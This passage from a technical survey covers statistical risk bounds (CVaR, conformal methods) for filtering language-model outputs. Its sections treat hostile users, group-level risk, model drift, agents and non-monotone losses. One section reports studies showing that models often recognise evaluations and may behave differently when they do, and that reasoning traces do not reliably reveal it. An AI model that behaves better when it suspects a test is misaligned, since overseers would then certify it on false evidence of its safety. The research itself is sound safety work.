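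The method covers CVaR, VaR and other weighted averages of quantiles, but its confidence intervals are asymptotic. Like the L-statistic bound, they can be unreliable when a few large losses dominate the tail. The correction also fails if the trusted sample contains no example of the machine's mistake. If 0.2% of outputs are severe and the machine misses them all, a trusted sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none.

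### Hostile users missing from the calibration set

A developer who calibrates before launch often has prompts from employees or volunteers, few of whom try to break the model. In the running example, the best proven bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 was 0.25. Suppose hostile users arrive after launch and get an answer with a loss of 1 every time, while everyone else's losses stay the same:

| Share of hostile prompts | Mean loss | CVaR at β = 0.9 | CVaR at β = 0.99 |
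|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.031 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.050 | 0.48 | 1 |

If one prompt in a hundred is hostile, the bound fails at β = 0.9, and at β = 0.99 hostile prompts account for the whole tail, although the mean loss rises by only 0.01.

The hostile users are missing from the sample because the developer sampled a different population, not because of the bad luck that δ allows for. If they had made up 1% of the sampled population, the probability that a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them would have been about 0.00004. Importance weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether.

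### What one user or topic can expect

Even when the calibration prompts are representative, the guarantee covers all prompts together. A group that makes up no more than a share α(1 − β) of prompts can receive the maximum loss every time while the overall CVaR stays at or below α. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.9, that share is 2.5%. Prompts on a sensitive topic can easily make up a smaller share than this, and prompts from a single user almost always do.

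The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Any of the earlier CVaR methods can be applied to each group as its own population, but each group then needs its own sample. Certifying a CVaR of 0.25 at β = 0.9 with 95% confidence takes at least 119 clean cases per group. For 20 topics, the minimum is 2,380 cases, or 4,740 if all 20 bounds must hold at once.

Groups cannot be made arbitrarily small. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) recall in *ReCIRC* that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input from a finite sample and without assumptions, unless its prediction sets are trivial. Their method keeps the overall guarantee and is designed to spread the risk more evenly.

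The method first uses one part of the data to train a model that predicts each input's expected loss at each threshold. Given a common risk budget *a*, it assigns each input the highest threshold at which the predicted loss is at most *a*, so difficult inputs get stricter thresholds. It then uses the second part of the data to calibrate *a* by the original rule for average loss. Since a larger budget never lowers the loss, the usual proof applies, and the overall average stays within the target even if the predictions are poor. For a single input at a fixed budget, the expected loss exceeds *a* by no more than the model underestimated it.

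The experiments used a target of 0.10 and 20 repetitions. The average of the highest group loss in each repetition fell on all eight tasks, including these four:

| Task | Worst group, one threshold | Worst group, ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps in medical images | 0.394 | 0.109 |
| Letter recognition | 0.286 | 0.185 |
| Topics of news articles | 0.172 | 0.114 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.202 | 0.128 |

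None of the tasks involved generated text. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues note that in some settings the advantage over a rival adaptive method was within sampling variability.

ReCIRC evens out average losses, but the tails may still be very different. If one user always gets a loss of 0.1 and another gets a loss of 0 in 90% of cases and 1 in the other 10%, both have an average loss of 0.1, but their CVaRs at β = 0.9 are 0.1 and 1, respectively.

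### New model versions and sampling settings

If a higher temperature increased the number of 0.5 losses in the running example from 20 to 40 and reduced the number of zeros by 20, the CVaR at β = 0.9 would rise from 0.21 to 0.29. This exceeds the certified 0.25, even though the prompts and the filter are unchanged. After changing the temperature or model version, the developer therefore has to generate new answers to the calibration prompts and have them rated.

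*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter for factual errors at different temperatures and with models from different providers. One version, which scores answers by their agreement with other answers to the same question, reduced errors by similar amounts across these settings. This suggests that the score is useful for many models, but doesn't show that one threshold is valid for all of them. Pang and colleagues state that their guarantees, which apply to average loss, depend on exchangeability. They leave prompt drift to future work.

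### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently during calibration because it recognises the prompts as a test. Suppose that 1% of its answers have a loss of 1 when it does not recognise a test, and that all its other answers have a loss of 0. If it recognises 80% of the calibration prompts and mistakes no real prompt for a test, the measured failure rate is 0.2% instead of 1%. At β = 0.99, the measured CVaR is 0.2 and the CVaR in deployment is 1. A larger calibration set makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

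Current models can often tell evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These results do not show that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

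The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and *SayDo* cautions that such suspicion does not appear to influence outcomes systematically.
- Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical.
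- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1%.
- The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with misuse.

Even the small effects in this list could matter for a tail bound. A change in behaviour on 1% of prompts is negligible for most benchmarks, but those prompts can make up the whole tail at β = 0.99.

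Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is not a reliable check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two versions, the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Beam's developers compare such mentions in their safety tests with those in real traffic, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the absence of mentions does not show that the model is unaware of being tested.

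Exchangeability can hold even if the model treats some prompts as tests. If the calibration prompts are a random sample of real traffic, with the same system prompt, tools and conversation history, nothing distinguishes them from other real prompts, so the model will treat both as tests equally often. Violations arise when developers write the calibration prompts themselves or run them in a different environment.

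*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tries to remove these cues before launch. The 2026 paper reports that simulated deployments kept three measures of GPT-5.2's test awareness within 2.6 times their rates in production. The simulations came closer to production rates than handcrafted alignment tests did, but they still aren't exchangeable with production.

After launch, a developer can get better evidence for the threshold by rating a random sample of the live system's outputs. The model generates the blocked answers too, so if the system records them, the sample gives the loss at every threshold. The developer still has to choose the first version's threshold using other evidence.

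### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent's actions affect what it sees next. If a filter blocks an agent's attempt to delete a file, the agent may try another command, and the rest of the run will then differ from the recorded one. The developer therefore cannot use one recorded run to compute the loss at every threshold, although this is possible for a single answer. An agent that learns from experience causes a further shift, because the updated agent chooses different actions from the one that produced the calibration data.

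Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the shift from updating. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how far a new policy may depart from it:

$$\pi_b(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ b\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

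Here *a* is an action, *x* is the situation and *b* is the setting to calibrate. A very small *b* gives the safe policy, and a very large *b* gives the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 1% of the time and the new policy 50% of the time. Bold actions have a loss of 1 in a tenth of cases, and cautious actions have no loss. Switching from the safe policy to the new one raises the average loss from 0.001 to 0.05 and the CVaR at β = 0.9 from 0.01 to 0.5. Data from the safe policy would therefore give a badly misleading bound for the new one. With *b* = 5, the agent takes bold actions about 9% of the time, and the average loss is 0.009.

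To choose *b*, the method weights each past loss by how much more likely the limited policy is to take that action than the policies that produced the data. It then raises *b* until the weighted average, with an allowance for the unknown next case, would exceed α. The expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen *b* changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another.

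In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on biomolecular design. Without a limit, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept the share under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method requires the probability of each action under both policies, which a black-box language model does not provide. Computing the exact weights is also impractical, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the distribution of situations stays the same, but an agent's earlier actions affect its later situations.

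One way round this is to treat a whole task as a single case, with the full sequence of steps as the action. But the probability ratios of the steps then multiply. If each of 50 steps is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the whole sequence is about 117 times as likely, so a few past runs would dominate the weighted average.

### Filters whose loss can fall as the threshold rises

The upward search also fails if a higher threshold can lower the loss on a prompt. This happens when the system ranks the answers that pass and shows only the most helpful one:

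| Answer | Machine score | Helpfulness | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.3 only A passes, and the loss is 0.6. At λ = 0.5 both pass, the system shows B, and the loss falls to 0.1. The worst-answer loss that Chen and colleagues use avoids this drop.

When there are many thresholds and their losses follow no order, the rule for average loss can pick one that looks safe by luck. Suppose 100 risky thresholds have independent losses, each with a true average of 0.15, and the target is 0.10. With 100 calibration cases, each threshold has a 5.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, so the expected loss is almost 0.15. With 1,000 cases, a false pass is very unlikely even among 100 thresholds.

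Aldirawi and colleagues turn this observation into a general bound. For *m* settings fixed in advance and independent cases, the expected loss under the ordinary rule is at most α + *D*, with

$$D=B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

provided the fallback setting has an expected loss of at most α. A filter that can block everything meets this condition. To get back to α, the user calibrates to the stricter target α − *D*.

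For 100 thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, *D* is 0.056 with 1,000 cases and 0.018 with 10,000. The running example's average loss of 0.021 is well below 0.056, so 1,000 cases are too few to certify it this way. The number of thresholds matters much less than the number of cases, since doubling the thresholds to 200 raises *D* only from 0.056 to 0.061. For this selection rule, the excess provably cannot shrink faster than $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$ in general.

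In an object detection test with 2,500 calibration images, the ordinary rule's average loss was close to the target of 0.33, but its loss exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 splits, which is normal for a guarantee that holds only on average. The stricter target lowered that share to about 1% and raised the average number of detections per image from 5.1 to 8.7. The exact guarantee probably did not apply, because the fallback setting's loss of about 0.32 was above the stricter target, which is about 0.29 by the formula.

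Prinster and colleagues give a different bound for such losses. They start from the safest setting and stop at the first one that fails. How far the risk can exceed the target depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the setting and how stable the chosen setting is. They used this rule to remove doubtful claims from medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. On average, the share of kept claims that were false stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as either of two more cautious methods. The bound does not directly cover the filter in the table above, whose loss jumps when B replaces A.

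### Which results cover CVaR

Only two of the approaches in this table limit CVaR as published or without modification:

| Approach | Problem | What it covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Few trusted labels | CVaR, VaR and other quantile averages | Asymptotic |
| Separate calibration of each group | Uneven risk between groups | CVaR | That of the bound used |
| Marcondes e Resende and colleagues | Uneven risk between inputs | Average loss | Average |
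| Prinster and colleagues | Shift caused by the agent's policy | Average loss | Average, with an excess |
| Aldirawi and colleagues | Loss that can rise and fall | Average loss | Average, with an excess |

The last three could limit CVaR if the user replaced each loss with the transformed loss of Yeh and colleagues, using a cut-off *t* chosen on other data. However, the transformed loss has a larger maximum. At β = 0.9 with *t* = 0, the maximum is 10 instead of 1, which raises the excess *D* for 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases from 0.056 to 0.56. Reducing *D* to 0.056 again would take 100,000 cases.

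For a loss that can rise and fall as the threshold changes, it takes less computation to apply Gaffke's bound to the transformed loss at each threshold and split δ among the thresholds. Splitting δ among 100 thresholds raises the 95% bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 in the running example from 0.25 to about 0.30.
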